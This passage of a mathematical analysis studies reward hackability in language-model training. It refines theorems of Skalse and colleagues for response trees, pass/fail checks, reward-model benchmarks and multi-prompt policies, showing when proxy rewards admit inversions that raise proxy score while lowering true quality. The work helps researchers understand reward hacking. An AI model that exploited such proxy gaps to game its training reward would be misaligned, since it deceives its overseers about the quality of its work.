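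Now suppose the points all lie on one line. If the line is vertical, the true reward is trivial, and if it is horizontal, the proxy is trivial. If it slopes down, the responses at its two ends form an inversion. If it slopes up, then G₂(y) = a·G₁(y) + b for every response, with a > 0. Averaging over responses gives J₂ = a·J₁ + b for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. This completes the proof for the set of all policies.

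The same condition appears in expected utility theory, where two utility functions rank all lotteries alike only if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. It applies here because a policy on a tree is a lottery over responses.

The plot also works for smaller sets of policies that contain an open set. A policy inside the open set gives every token some probability, so a small change in its response probabilities requires only small changes in its token probabilities. The set therefore includes every response distribution close enough to the policy's own. On the plot, these distributions cover a small disc if the hull has an interior and a short piece of the line if it does not, so the same cases apply. This argument doesn't need invariance of domain, because products of token probabilities turn a policy into a response distribution and ratios turn it back.

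In other environments, equivalent rewards can differ in more ways than they can on a tree. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a general result that two rewards order all policies identically exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state without changing its average over the possible next states. On a tree, each action can lead to only one next state, so redistribution cannot affect any reward the model receives. Scaling accounts for a, and shaping with a non-zero potential at the root accounts for b. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that, in any environment, such shaping is the only way to shift every return by the same constant, apart from changes to the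 reward for transitions that can never occur.

### Three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with the following rewards.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| always C | 0 | 0 |
| always B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| always A | 1 | 1 |
| A or C with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy ranks the three responses correctly, so no inversion occurs among policies that each write only one response. But it overrates B, whose point lies well above the line from C to A. Switching from an even mixture of A and C to always writing B raises the proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0.4.

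Any mixture of A and C that gives A a probability between 0.4 and 0.9 would work equally well. These limits are the α and β of the coin-toss argument when π is "always B".

A hackable pair of rewards on a tree always has an inversion that involves at most three responses. If no two responses form an inversion, then some three are not on one line when each response is plotted by its two rewards. Both rewards put these three in the same order, apart from ties. The middle response lies off the line between the other two, so some mixture of those two scores higher than it on one reward and lower on the other. Skalse and colleagues motivate their theorem with an example of the same kind, in which an agent can stay at a middle position or move to either side with equal chance. A bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy rank these two options differently.

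A safe proxy must therefore get the spacing of responses right as well as their order. Here it would have to place B 40% of the way from C to A. This is hard for reward models trained on pairs of responses, because each comparison records only which response someone preferred. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov and colleagues use to describe such data, the size of the gap between two responses depends on how consistently people prefer one to the other. If almost everyone prefers A to B for a minor reason, the gap will still be large.

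### A pass/fail check in place of graded quality

Many tasks for language models have a proxy reward with only two values. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a typical reward as an indicator of whether the final answer is correct. With γ = 1, the return vector is then a list of ones and zeros.

Suppose the task is to write a program and the check is a set of tests. A clear program that passes has true quality 1, a clumsy program that passes has 0.6, and a program that fails has 0. A model that writes the clear program 90% of the time and a failing one otherwise has a pass rate of 90% and an average true quality of 0.9. A model that always writes the clumsy program has a pass rate of 100% but an average true quality of 0.6. Training that raises the pass rate from 90% to 100% could therefore make the programs worse on average.

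On the plot, every response to a pass/fail task has height 0 or 1. If some responses pass and others fail, the points lie on a single upward line only if all passing responses are equally good and all failing responses are equally bad. A pass/fail check used as a proxy for graded quality is therefore always hackable, even if all passing responses are equally good. Suppose some failing answers are useful and others are gibberish. A model that always gives a useful failing answer has a pass rate of zero, so a model that writes gibberish but occasionally guesses correctly scores higher on the check.

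Errors in the check have the same effect even when answers are either right or wrong, with nothing in between. Suppose the check accepts one wrong answer but otherwise makes no mistakes. A model that always gives that answer gets a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. A model that is right half the time, and otherwise gives wrong answers that the check rejects, gets 0.5 on both.

### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

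Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to three policy sets. Corollary 1 covers the set of all stationary policies. Corollary 2 addresses the hopes that training will escape the theorem by discarding poor policies or by ending with policies that hardly randomise.

If the hull has an interior, restricting attention to policies whose value is within ε of the best possible still leaves an inversion, for every ε > 0. On the plot, these policies occupy a strip along the right edge of the hull if "best" refers to the true reward, and along the top edge if it refers to the proxy. The hull has interior points arbitrarily close to each of its corners, so the strip contains a small disc and therefore an inversion.

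The two versions of the strip differ in how much harm they allow. If the strip is defined by the true reward, every policy in it is within ε of the best, so an inversion can lower the true reward by at most ε. But a designer who needs a proxy usually can't check the true reward, and a strip defined by the proxy has no such limit. In the example with three responses, take the policies whose proxy value is at least 0.9. One of them writes A with probability 0.93 and C otherwise, and scores 0.93 on both rewards. Another writes A or B with equal probability, and has a proxy value of 0.95 but a true value of 0.7. Moving from the first policy to the second lowers the true reward by 0.23, more than twice the tolerance of 0.1.

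The second hope involves δ-deterministic policies, which give some action a probability of at least δ in every state, for some δ < 1. The published proof takes a deterministic policy and, with probability ε, replaces its action with a uniformly random one. The printed condition is δ < ε < 1, which must be a mistake, because a policy that picks at random most of the time is not nearly deterministic. The condition should instead require ε to be small, and the result holds if ε < 1 − δ.

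On a tree, the coin-toss argument doesn't directly apply to this set, because an even mixture of two deterministic policies is not nearly deterministic at the prefix where they split. But small mixtures are enough. Suppose three responses have points that are not on one line, and let X and Y be two that share the longest prefix. A policy can write X nearly always, and Y or the third response with two small probabilities. Wherever these paths split, one token has nearly all of the probability. Varying the two small probabilities moves the pair of values over a small triangle on the plot, and some two policies in that triangle form an inversion. If the points are all on one downward-sloping line, the deterministic policies for the two outermost points already form an inversion.

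A policy can be nearly deterministic at every token and still produce highly varied responses. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps. It produces its greedy response, made up entirely of top tokens, with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. On average, it departs from the top token 10 times. For the greedy response to have a probability of 0.99, the top token would need a probability of about 0.99999 at every step. Many of the other responses may be just as good as the greedy one, but the randomisation behind the theorem still occurs in ordinary text generation, even when the top token has a probability close to 1 at every step.

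### A proof from gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the theorem with an argument that also covers errors in a model of the environment. The argument of Skalse and colleagues does not extend to such errors, because value is linear in rewards but not in transition probabilities. The 2026 paper instead uses the gradient of each value function, the direction in policy space in which the value rises fastest.

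If some direction raises J₁ and lowers J₂, short steps forwards and backwards along it give two policies that form an inversion. Such a direction exists wherever the two gradients lie along different lines or point in opposite directions. If no such direction exists anywhere, the gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero, and the paper proves that J₁ and J₂ are then equivalent. Two value functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent therefore have an inversion on any policy set that contains an open set, which for rewards is the 2022 theorem.

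Most of the proof deals with that remaining case, because gradients that agree within the open set might disagree elsewhere. The paper rules this out by showing that value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The behaviour of such a function in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

This step is unnecessary in a tree because value is linear in the response probabilities. The gradients of the proxy and true values are therefore the same at every policy, so they either always agree or never do. In the example with three responses, suppose a policy moves probability to B, taking equal amounts from A and C. Each 0.01 moved raises its proxy value by 0.004 and lowers its true value by 0.001. Any policy that gives some probability to both A and C can make this change.

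The paper's results on faulty transition models matter less here because, when the language model writes the whole text, the result of appending a token is known with certainty.

### How much does a strict definition prove?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "strict, arguably too strict", mainly because it also counts policies with a low proxy value and a high true value, which training may never find. They add that simple policies of this kind do matter, because training might find one early and lead the designers to trust the proxy, and true reward would then fall as training continued. Restricting the definition to sequences of policies along which the proxy rises would not make it less strict, because any inversion is already such a sequence with two steps.

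The definition is very strict on a tree. The proxies equivalent to a given true reward have only two free numbers, a and b, while a return vector has one entry for each response. Suppose a proxy matches the true reward exactly, except that it scores one response a billionth too high. Unless the other responses are all equally good, the points no longer lie on one line and the pair is hackable. The definition therefore puts a nearly perfect reward model in the same category as a useless one.

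A graded version of the definition can separate them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes one for transition models, which counts an inversion only if both differences in value exceed some threshold ε. Skalse and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for the true reward alone. For rewards on a tree, applying the threshold to both differences leads to a simple bound. Let e(y) = G₂(y) − G₁(y) be the proxy's error on response y, and suppose that π has the higher true value and π′ the higher proxy value. Adding the two differences gives

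[J₁(π) − J₁(π′)] + [J₂(π′) − J₂(π)] = Σ_y p′(y)·e(y) − Σ_y p(y)·e(y)

where p and p′ are the response probabilities of π and π′. The right-hand side is a difference between two averages of the error, so it can't exceed the largest error minus the smallest. The smaller of the two differences in value is therefore at most half of that spread. In the example with three responses, the error is 0.5 for B and 0 for the others, so the bound is 0.25. Comparing "always B" with a policy that writes A with probability 0.65 and C otherwise attains it exactly. For the proxy that is off by a billionth, the bound is half a billionth.

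The bound depends on the worst errors over all possible responses, which can be large even when average accuracy is good. For example, a reward model that scores ordinary text well but badly overrates one strange string has a large spread. The bound also depends on the units of the proxy, which don't affect the original definition.

Even a large inversion doesn't mean that training will lower the true reward. In the example, moving probability from any response to one with a higher proxy reward also raises the true reward, so an optimiser that can choose any response will end at A, the best one. Training can go wrong if the model can't choose so freely. Suppose that an ambitious answer turns out to be A half the time and C half the time, and the model can't tell in advance which. It can then choose only between the ambitious answer and the safe answer B, and training on the proxy favours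 B.

For these reasons, Skalse and colleagues go too far when they write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Learned rewards are almost certainly hackable on a tree, where the slightest error is usually enough. But it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimised, since Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does rule out any safety guarantee based on the proxy alone, unless the proxy matches the true reward up to scale and a constant. Any other guarantee has to limit which policies training can reach or how hard it optimises.

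## What is left of the results for deterministic policies and finite policy sets?

For a single prompt, a deterministic policy always writes the same response, so two rewards are unhackable on the set of deterministic policies exactly when no two responses form an inversion. Safe proxies do exist on this set. The existence theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires only three different responses, and their test for simplifications reduces to counting the distinct values of the true reward.

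### Comparing fixed responses

Checking for hackability on this set only requires comparing the two return vectors. The rewards are unhackable exactly when all the responses can be put in a single list along which neither return ever falls. If there is no inversion, sorting the responses by true return and breaking ties by proxy return produces such a list, because the proxy return can't fall where the true return rises, and the tie-breaking keeps it from falling within a tie. Conversely, if such a list exists, no pair in it can be an inversion.

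The responses A, B and C from the previous section pass this test, and B's proxy return could be anywhere from C's to A's without causing an inversion. When the model can also mix A and C, only one value in that range avoids an inversion.

With deterministic policies, the proxy can also be slightly wrong without reversing any pair. Let δ be the smallest gap between two different true returns. If the proxy's error on every response is less than δ/2, the proxy can't reverse the order of any pair. The previous section's proxy, off by a billionth on one response, is therefore usually harmless here. But if the true returns lie between 0 and 1 and take m different values, δ is at most 1/(m − 1), so a finely graded true reward allows only tiny errors.

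A model behaves deterministically under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. But training usually samples tokens at random, and with several prompts a policy chooses a response to each, so comparing single responses is no longer enough.

### Finding a safe proxy

The proof of the existence theorem constructs an unhackable proxy for any reward R₁. If R₁ is trivial, any non-trivial reward will do. Otherwise, Skalse and colleagues gradually change R₁ into −R₁, which ranks every pair of policies in the opposite order. Each strict preference must pass through a tie before it reverses. When the first tie appears, no preference has reversed, so the reward at that moment is unhackable with respect to R₁. It isn't equivalent to R₁ because it ties a pair that R₁ separates. The policy set must be finite because an infinite set can contain pairs with arbitrarily small differences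 in value, and then there may be no first tie.

Geometrically, the proof rotates the reward's contour lines, along which value is constant, until one of them passes through two policies that used to lie on different lines. The path from R₁ to −R₁ has to avoid the trivial rewards. It can't be a straight line, because halfway along that line the reward is zero everywhere and all the policies tie.

For example, let the true returns of A, B and C be (1, 0.4, 0). Move in a straight line towards (0, 1, 0), and from there to (−1, −0.4, 0). After a fraction t of the first leg, the returns are

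(1 − t, 0.4 + 0.6t, 0)

The returns of A and B become equal at t = 0.375, where the returns of A, B and C are (0.625, 0.625, 0). The proxy at this t ties A with B and ranks both above C. On a tree, one can give two neighbouring responses the same return directly, without a path. The general proof needs a path because, in other environments, changing the value of one policy can change the values of others.

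The true reward can still fall under a safe proxy of this kind. A and B have the same proxy reward, so training on the proxy doesn't favor A, and the model may drift from A to B. The definition doesn't count this as hacking because the proxy reward doesn't rise.

### Why two responses are not enough

In a tree with a single prefix and two tokens, there are only two responses, and a reward is a pair of numbers. The trivial rewards are the pairs with equal entries, which form a diagonal line in the plane. A non-trivial R₁ and its opposite −R₁ lie on different sides of this line, so every path between them passes through a trivial reward. The two responses tie only on this line, so no non-trivial reward on the path ties them.

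Skalse and colleagues miss this case because they undercount the dimensions of the set of trivial rewards. A trivial reward can give all policies any common value, which adds a dimension that they leave out. They therefore calculate that the set has at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards, which here would make it a single point.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. This corrects the dimension count because it guarantees three policies whose occupancy measures form a triangle. A trivial reward must then satisfy two independent equations, so the set of trivial rewards has at least two fewer dimensions than the whole space, and a path can go around it.

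On a tree, any three different responses meet the condition because their corners are affinely independent. The condition can fail when a policy randomises. For example, "always A", "always C" and an even mixture of the two lie on a line, so the mixture's expected reward is always halfway between those of the other two. If one reward ranks the three policies strictly, any other reward must therefore give the same order, the reverse order or a three-way tie.

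### When can a reward be simplified?

A simplification must preserve every tie in the true reward. On a tree, a true reward with m different values sorts the responses into m groups, so a simplification must give each group a single value. It also can't reverse the order of the groups, so it can only merge neighbouring ones. A non-trivial simplification must merge at least two groups but leave at least two different values, which is possible exactly when m is at least 3.

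A simplification can keep or close each of the m − 1 gaps between neighbouring groups. Keeping them all gives an equivalent reward and closing them all gives a trivial one, which leaves 2^(m−1) − 2 ways to simplify. The return vector (3, 2, 1, 0) has m = 4, so it can be simplified in six ways.

A true reward that only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones has m = 2, so it has no non-trivial simplification. It can still have a safe proxy that isn't equivalent to it. Suppose one right answer and two wrong ones have true returns (1, 0, 0). A proxy with returns (1, 0.5, 0) gives partial credit to one of the wrong answers. It causes no inversion among fixed responses, but it isn't a simplification because it gives different returns to two responses that are tied under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward a refinement.

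The published dimension test should give the same answer. It proceeds as follows for a tree with N responses:

1. Group the responses by true return.
2. In each group, choose one response and subtract its occupancy measure from those of the others. A group of n responses gives n − 1 independent differences.
3. Count the independent differences across all the groups. The corners are affinely independent, so differences from separate groups are independent too, and the total is N − m.
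4. Check whether this total is at least two less than the dimension of the set of occupancy measures.

The simplex has dimension N − 1, so the condition is N − m ≤ N − 3, or m ≥ 3, as before. The published definition of dimension gives N here, so the condition becomes N − m ≤ N − 2, or m ≥ 2. This wrongly implies that a right-or-wrong reward has a non-trivial simplification.

The appendix of Skalse and colleagues also defines D as the number of linearly independent occupancy measures. It represents rewards as vectors with D entries and treats a reward as trivial only if its vector is zero. This fails when D = N, because a reward that gives every response a return of 1 is trivial but has a non-zero vector. Translating the occupancy measures so that one of them lies at the origin reduces D to N − 1 and makes the step work.

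The error carries over to the corollary that a reward has a non-trivial simplification whenever the set contains at least two policies and no two of them have the same value under that reward. The set must contain at least three policies if they are fixed responses on a tree. In general, the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line.

### Ties that force other ties

In other environments, a reward with three different values may have no non-trivial simplification. In the two-state example of Skalse and colleagues, the average value of "always 0" and "always 1" must equal a weighted average of the values of "stay" and "switch". Suppose a reward gives "always 0" the value −1, "always 1" the value 1, and both "stay" and "switch" the value 0. A simplification would have to keep the values of "stay" and "switch" equal and make the value of "always 0" or "always 1" equal to them.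 By the equality above, the fourth policy would then have the same value too, so the simplification would be trivial.

The same constraint limits how far a strict ordering can be simplified, as a comparison with the four-response tree shows.

| | Two-state example | Four-response tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the occupancy polytope | 2 | 3 |
| Strict orderings that some reward produces | 12 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
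| Non-trivial simplifications of each such ordering | 2 | 6 |

A reward can impose similar restrictions even when the environment doesn't. Skalse and colleagues note that their cleaning robot is equivalent to a one-step bandit with eight arms and a special reward structure. Writing the robot's choices as three yes-or-no tokens gives a tree with eight responses. The tree allows all 40,320 strict orderings of these responses, but the robot's reward is a sum of non-negative amounts for the three rooms, which allows only 12. There are six ways to rank the rooms by value, and for each, the most valuable room can be worth more or less than the other two together.

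One tie also forces others under this reward. If cleaning the attic makes no difference when the other two rooms are clean, the attic is worth nothing, so cleaning it makes no difference in any other case either. A grading rubric that adds fixed points for separate features of a response has the same structure, so removing one feature from the rubric ties every pair of responses that differ only in that feature.

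### Finite sets that include randomising policies

The theorems on finite sets also cover policies that randomise, as long as there are finitely many. The choice of safe proxies shrinks quickly as the set grows. In the example with A, B and C, B's true return is 0.4. If the proxy returns of A and C stay at 1 and 0, we can ask which proxy returns for B avoid an inversion.

| Policies in the set | Safe proxy returns for B |
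|---|---|
| always A, always B, always C | 0 to 1 |
| the same, plus an even mixture of A and C | 0 to 0.5 |
| the same, plus mixtures of A and C in steps of 10% | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| the same, plus mixtures of A and C in steps of 1% | 0.39 to 0.41 |

The last set is still finite and has many safe proxies, so the existence theorem holds. But all of these proxies nearly match the true reward's spacing, and the impossibility theorem requires an exact match.

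Some infinite sets also allow simplifications. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, the set contains "always A" and every mixture of B and C. A proxy that ties B with C also ties all their mixtures, and it can still rank A above them. This is safe because the set contains no mixtures that involve A. With a different infinite set of mixtures, the same proxy causes an inversion. The paper gives no general test for infinite sets that contain no open set.

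### Pairwise accuracy as a sample of inversions

Benchmarks for reward models test for inversions between fixed responses. In the usual format, each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model gives the better response a higher score. If the benchmark's labels agree with the true reward, every pair the reward model ranks in the wrong order is an inversion. A tie also counts as an error, although it isn't an inversion.

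*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests for different styles of answer, such as a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. Each prompt has four candidate responses, only one of which fits the request. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The highest best-of-four accuracy, which requires the fitting response to outscore all three others, was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

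Reward models do better on some other benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a best-of-four format, and the top model averaged 84.1% across six domains but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. On counselling dialogues in *PRMB* (2026), the leading model had a pairwise accuracy of about 84% but picked the best of several responses only 61% of the time.

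*RM-OPD* (2026) splits each best-of-four item in *RewardBench 2* into three separate comparisons, so its accuracy figures on that benchmark aren't directly comparable with the original ones. A reward model that fails a best-of-four item gets at least one of its three comparisons wrong, so a best-of-four score of 66.3% means that between 11% and 34% of the comparisons were wrong.

The results also suggest that errors cluster. If a reward model got each comparison right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right only 34% of the time. The best model tested by Zhou and Li did so 49% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated on fewer prompts.

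### What an error rate implies

Raising pairwise accuracy from 70% to 99% doesn't make a reward model unhackable, even for policies that never randomise, because some inversions remain. The error rate also doesn't show how much harm those inversions can do. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses with true returns from 1 to 100, which makes 4,950 pairs, and there are three proxies. The first is correct except that it gives the worst response the highest score. The second divides 99 of the responses into blocks of three with consecutive returns and reverses the order within each block. The third gives the worst response 0 and all the others 1.

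| Proxy | Inversions | Pairwise accuracy | Largest true loss in an inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst response ranked first | 99 | 98% | 99 |
| blocks of three reversed | 99 | 98% | 2 |
| worst response 0, all others 1 | 0 | 2% | none |

The two proxies with 98% accuracy have the same number of inversions, but one leads an optimiser to the worst response and the other to the third best. The proxy with 2% accuracy is unhackable on fixed responses because nearly all its errors are ties. It is also nearly useless, since it trains a model only to avoid the worst response.

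A reward model can score perfectly on a benchmark and still invert some pairs. If it correctly orders 3,000 pairs drawn at random, one can be about 95% confident that it inverts fewer than 0.1% of all pairs. But when a prompt has 10^470 possible responses, that fraction can still include an enormous number of pairs, and optimisation may favour exactly the responses that the reward model overrates.

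Benchmark pairs aren't a random sample. RM-Bench, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes it, deliberately sets errors of content against superficial polish. The measured error rate therefore depends on the designers' choice of pairs as well as on the reward model. Best-of-four items also omit half the possible comparisons, because they compare the best response with the other three but don't rank those three against each other.

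Zhou and Li use another measure that can reveal inversions without labels. They rephrase each prompt in two ways and check whether the reward model always ranks the four responses in the same order. If the rephrasing doesn't change which responses are better but two rankings differ, at least one contains an inversion, unless they differ only in ties or on pairs that are equally good.

A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks is an uncertain guide to the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer benchmark correlate strongly with performance when a reward model selects the best of several responses. But they warn that the top-scoring reward model may not be the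 best choice for training, and that performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the model being trained come from different model families. One possible explanation is that training depends on how the reward model ranks the responses of the model being trained, while the benchmark's responses come from many other models.

Even a reward model that ranks every possible response correctly can be hackable once policies randomise, as the example with A, B and C shows. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this, because it stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order. One part of *RewardBench 2* tests the spacing between scores, using questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread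 among the right ones.

Passing this test limits how far an inversion can lower accuracy. Suppose that all wrong answers score 0, the lowest-scoring right answer scores g, and the highest scores g + w. A policy that is right with probability q has a proxy value of at least q·g, and a less accurate policy, right with probability q′, has a proxy value of at most q′·(g + w). The less accurate policy can have the higher proxy value only if q′ > q·g/(g + w). If w is less than g, this bound is more than q/2, so switching to a policy with a higher proxy value can't reduce the share of right answers by half or more.

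It can still lower that share considerably. If "green" scores 3, "red" scores 5 and wrong answers score 0, the reward model passes the test. But a policy that answers "red" 70% of the time and gives wrong answers otherwise has a proxy value of 3.5, while one that always answers "green" has a proxy value of 3.

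## What changes when one policy answers many prompts?

With several prompts, a proxy reward must correctly capture both the reward spacing between responses to each prompt and how much each prompt matters relative to the others. Two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if the same constant a > 0 converts true reward into proxy reward for every prompt. Deterministic policies also lose much of the safety they had with one prompt, because their value is now an average over the answers to different prompts.

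### One simplex per prompt

Let μ(x) > 0 be the probability of prompt x, and suppose there are finitely many prompts. In the decision process, μ is the distribution over starting states, and each prompt is the root of its own tree. The value of a policy is

J(π) = Σ_x μ(x) Σ_y p(y | x) · G(x, y)

where p(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x and G(x, y) is its return. The trees share no states, so the occupancy measure splits into one block per prompt. Each block is the single-prompt occupancy measure multiplied by μ(x), and a policy can choose each block independently of the rest. The occupancy polytope is therefore a product of simplices, each shrunk by the frequency of its prompt.

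Each corner of the product of simplices corresponds to a choice of one response for every prompt. The number of corners is therefore the product of the numbers of responses, while the dimension is the sum of the simplices' dimensions. Two prompts with three responses each give nine corners in four dimensions, whereas a four-dimensional simplex has five corners.

Two prompts with two responses each give a rectangle. Write J(12) for the value of the policy that gives response 1 to the first prompt and response 2 to the second. Then

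J(11) + J(22) = J(12) + J(21)

because each side counts every response once. This equation restricts how a reward can order the policies, as the equation in the two-state example of Skalse and colleagues did. The best policy must combine the better response to each prompt, and the worst must combine the two worse ones. That leaves four choices for the best policy and two orders for the middle pair, so only 8 of the 24 strict orderings are possible. On a single tree with four responses, all 24 are.

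### One scale for every prompt

As in the single-prompt proof, each prompt's responses can be plotted by true and proxy return. A policy picks a point in the convex hull of each prompt's plot, and its pair of values is the average of these points, weighted by μ. The set of achievable pairs is convex, so, by the earlier argument, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable exactly when the set lies on one upward-sloping line.

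Now hold the policy fixed on every prompt except x. As the answers to x vary, the pair of values traces a copy of that prompt's hull, shrunk by μ(x). If the whole set lies on a line with slope a, each prompt's responses must therefore lie on a line with the same slope, although its height can differ. This gives

proxy(x, y) = a · true(x, y) + b(x)

with one a > 0 for all prompts. Conversely, averaging this formula over prompts and responses gives J₂ = a · J₁ + Σ_x μ(x) b(x), so the two rewards order all policies identically. If all the responses to some prompt are equally good, the proxy must also score them equally. The prompt frequencies don't appear in the condition at all.

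The same condition follows from the general result on equivalent rewards in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Scaling multiplies every reward in the environment by the same number, but shaping can set a different potential at each root. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the offset b(x) is the negative of the potential at the root of x. This offset doesn't change the ordering of policies because the policy does not affect the initial state, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes.

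A reward model can therefore score every answer about cooking two points higher than every answer about law without creating an inversion. This is convenient because comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine b(x).

Differences in scale between prompts can matter when one policy answers them all. Suppose two equally likely prompts each have a right and a wrong answer. The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proxy is the same, except that it gives 3 for a right answer to the second prompt. The proxy is equivalent to the true reward on each prompt alone.

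| Chance of a right answer (first prompt, second prompt) | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy value and lowers the true one.

Reward models trained on comparisons are likely to give more weight to prompts on which people agree, whether or not those prompts are more important. The Bradley–Terry model sets the difference in reward between two responses to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 95% of people prefer the same response on one prompt and 60% do on another, the differences are 2.94 and 0.41, so the first prompt counts about seven times as much.

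The earlier bound on the size of an inversion carries over with a small change. With e(x, y) for the proxy's error, the smaller of the two differences in value is at most half of

Σ_x μ(x) · (max_y e(x, y) − min_y e(x, y))

This is the spread in error within each prompt, averaged over prompts. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels inside that prompt's bracket, and a badly scored prompt adds to the bound in proportion to its frequency.

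### Deterministic policies imitate random ones

Suppose one policy answers two equally likely copies of the earlier prompt. In each copy, responses A, B and C have true returns of 1, 0.4 and 0 and proxy returns of 1, 0.9 and 0. With one copy, the proxy was safe for deterministic policies.

| Answers to the two prompts | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| B and B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

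The two policies form an inversion even though neither randomises, because answering A to one prompt and C to another has the same average return as tossing a coin between A and C on a single prompt.

The proxy return of B must be more accurate when there are more prompts of this kind. Suppose there are n of them, all equally likely, and let β be the proxy return of B. If a policy answers A to i prompts and C to j − i others, switching all j answers to B changes the total true return by 0.4j − i and the total proxy return by βj − i. These changes have opposite signs exactly when i/j lies strictly between 0.4 and β. A value of β is therefore safe only if no fraction with a denominator of n or less lies strictly between 0.4 and β.

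| Number of prompts | Safe proxy returns for B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.375 to 0.429 |
| 100 | 0.398 to 0.402 |

The set of deterministic policies is still finite, so the existence theorem guarantees a safe proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. But with 100 prompts, such a proxy has to place B almost exactly where the true reward does.

### How averages fill in the gaps

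The prompts don't have to resemble each other for this to happen. The Shapley–Folkman theorem states that a sum of many sets is nearly convex, even if the individual sets are not. Here the sets are the plots of responses, one set per prompt. According to *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017), Shapley and Folkman derived the theorem in private communications and Starr first published it in 1969. Economists have used it to prove that large markets have equilibria even when individual buyers have non-convex preferences.

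In *An improved bound for sumsets of thick compact sets*, Kominers (2026) uses a counting argument to prove that any randomising policy on n prompts has the same true and proxy values as some policy that randomises on at most two of them. The weights p(y | x) of any policy with those values are non-negative and satisfy n + 2 linear equations, one for each prompt, whose weights must sum to 1, and one for each of the two rewards. The original policy's weights solve these equations, so by a theorem of Carathéodory, some solution has at most n + 2 positive weights. Each prompt needs at least one positive weight, which leaves at most two extra, so at most two prompts can have more than one possible response.

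A policy that randomises on two prompts can therefore match the values of any policy, however many prompts there are. Kominers removes the remaining randomness by drawing a fixed response for each of those two prompts from the policy's own probabilities. If each prompt's points fit in a circle of radius R, the expected squared error in the sum is at most 2R². At least one possible draw has a squared error no larger than this average, so its error is at most R√2.

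Policy values are averages over prompts, so with n equally likely prompts one divides this error by n. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, each plot fits in a square with sides of length 1, which fits in a circle of radius 1/√2. The error is then at most 1/n. (With unequal frequencies, it is at most the frequency of the most common prompt.)

Replacing two stochastic policies with deterministic ones therefore changes the difference between their values by at most 2/n under either reward. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, if two stochastic policies show an inversion in which both differences exceed 0.002, then two deterministic policies show one too. So greedy decoding offers little protection against reward hacking on a varied workload, provided the model can choose its answer to each prompt separately.

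### The cleaning robot as three prompts

The cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues also fits this description. The attic, the bedroom and the kitchen can be treated as three equally likely prompts, each with the two answers "clean" and "leave". A policy's value is then the average reward across the rooms instead of the sum, which doesn't change how policies rank. The occupancy polytope is a cube, and the eight deterministic policies are its corners.

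Let v be the difference between two policies, with one entry per room. For deterministic policies each entry is −1, 0 or 1, and for stochastic policies it can be any number from −1 to 1. An inversion is a v that raises the total true reward and lowers the total proxy reward.

This explains why the earlier pair with true rewards (1, 1, 1) and proxy rewards (1, 1, 0) is unhackable for a deterministic robot. Lowering the proxy reward means losing at least one point of true reward from the attic and bedroom, and cleaning the kitchen can add back only one point, so the true reward can't rise. A proxy of (1, 0, 0) allows an inversion, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but a lower true reward (1 against 2).

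Even the first pair of rewards is hackable if the robot can act stochastically. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, gives a total of 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen gives a true total of 1 and a proxy total of 0. The shared-scale condition predicts this, because the ratio of proxy to true reward is 1 for two of the rooms and 0 for the kitchen.

Adding a second house has the same effect for a deterministic robot. The proxy was safe with one house only because it left out a single room, and with two houses it leaves out two kitchens. Cleaning both kitchens has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0, while cleaning one attic has a reward of 1 under both, so the two rewards rank these options in opposite orders.

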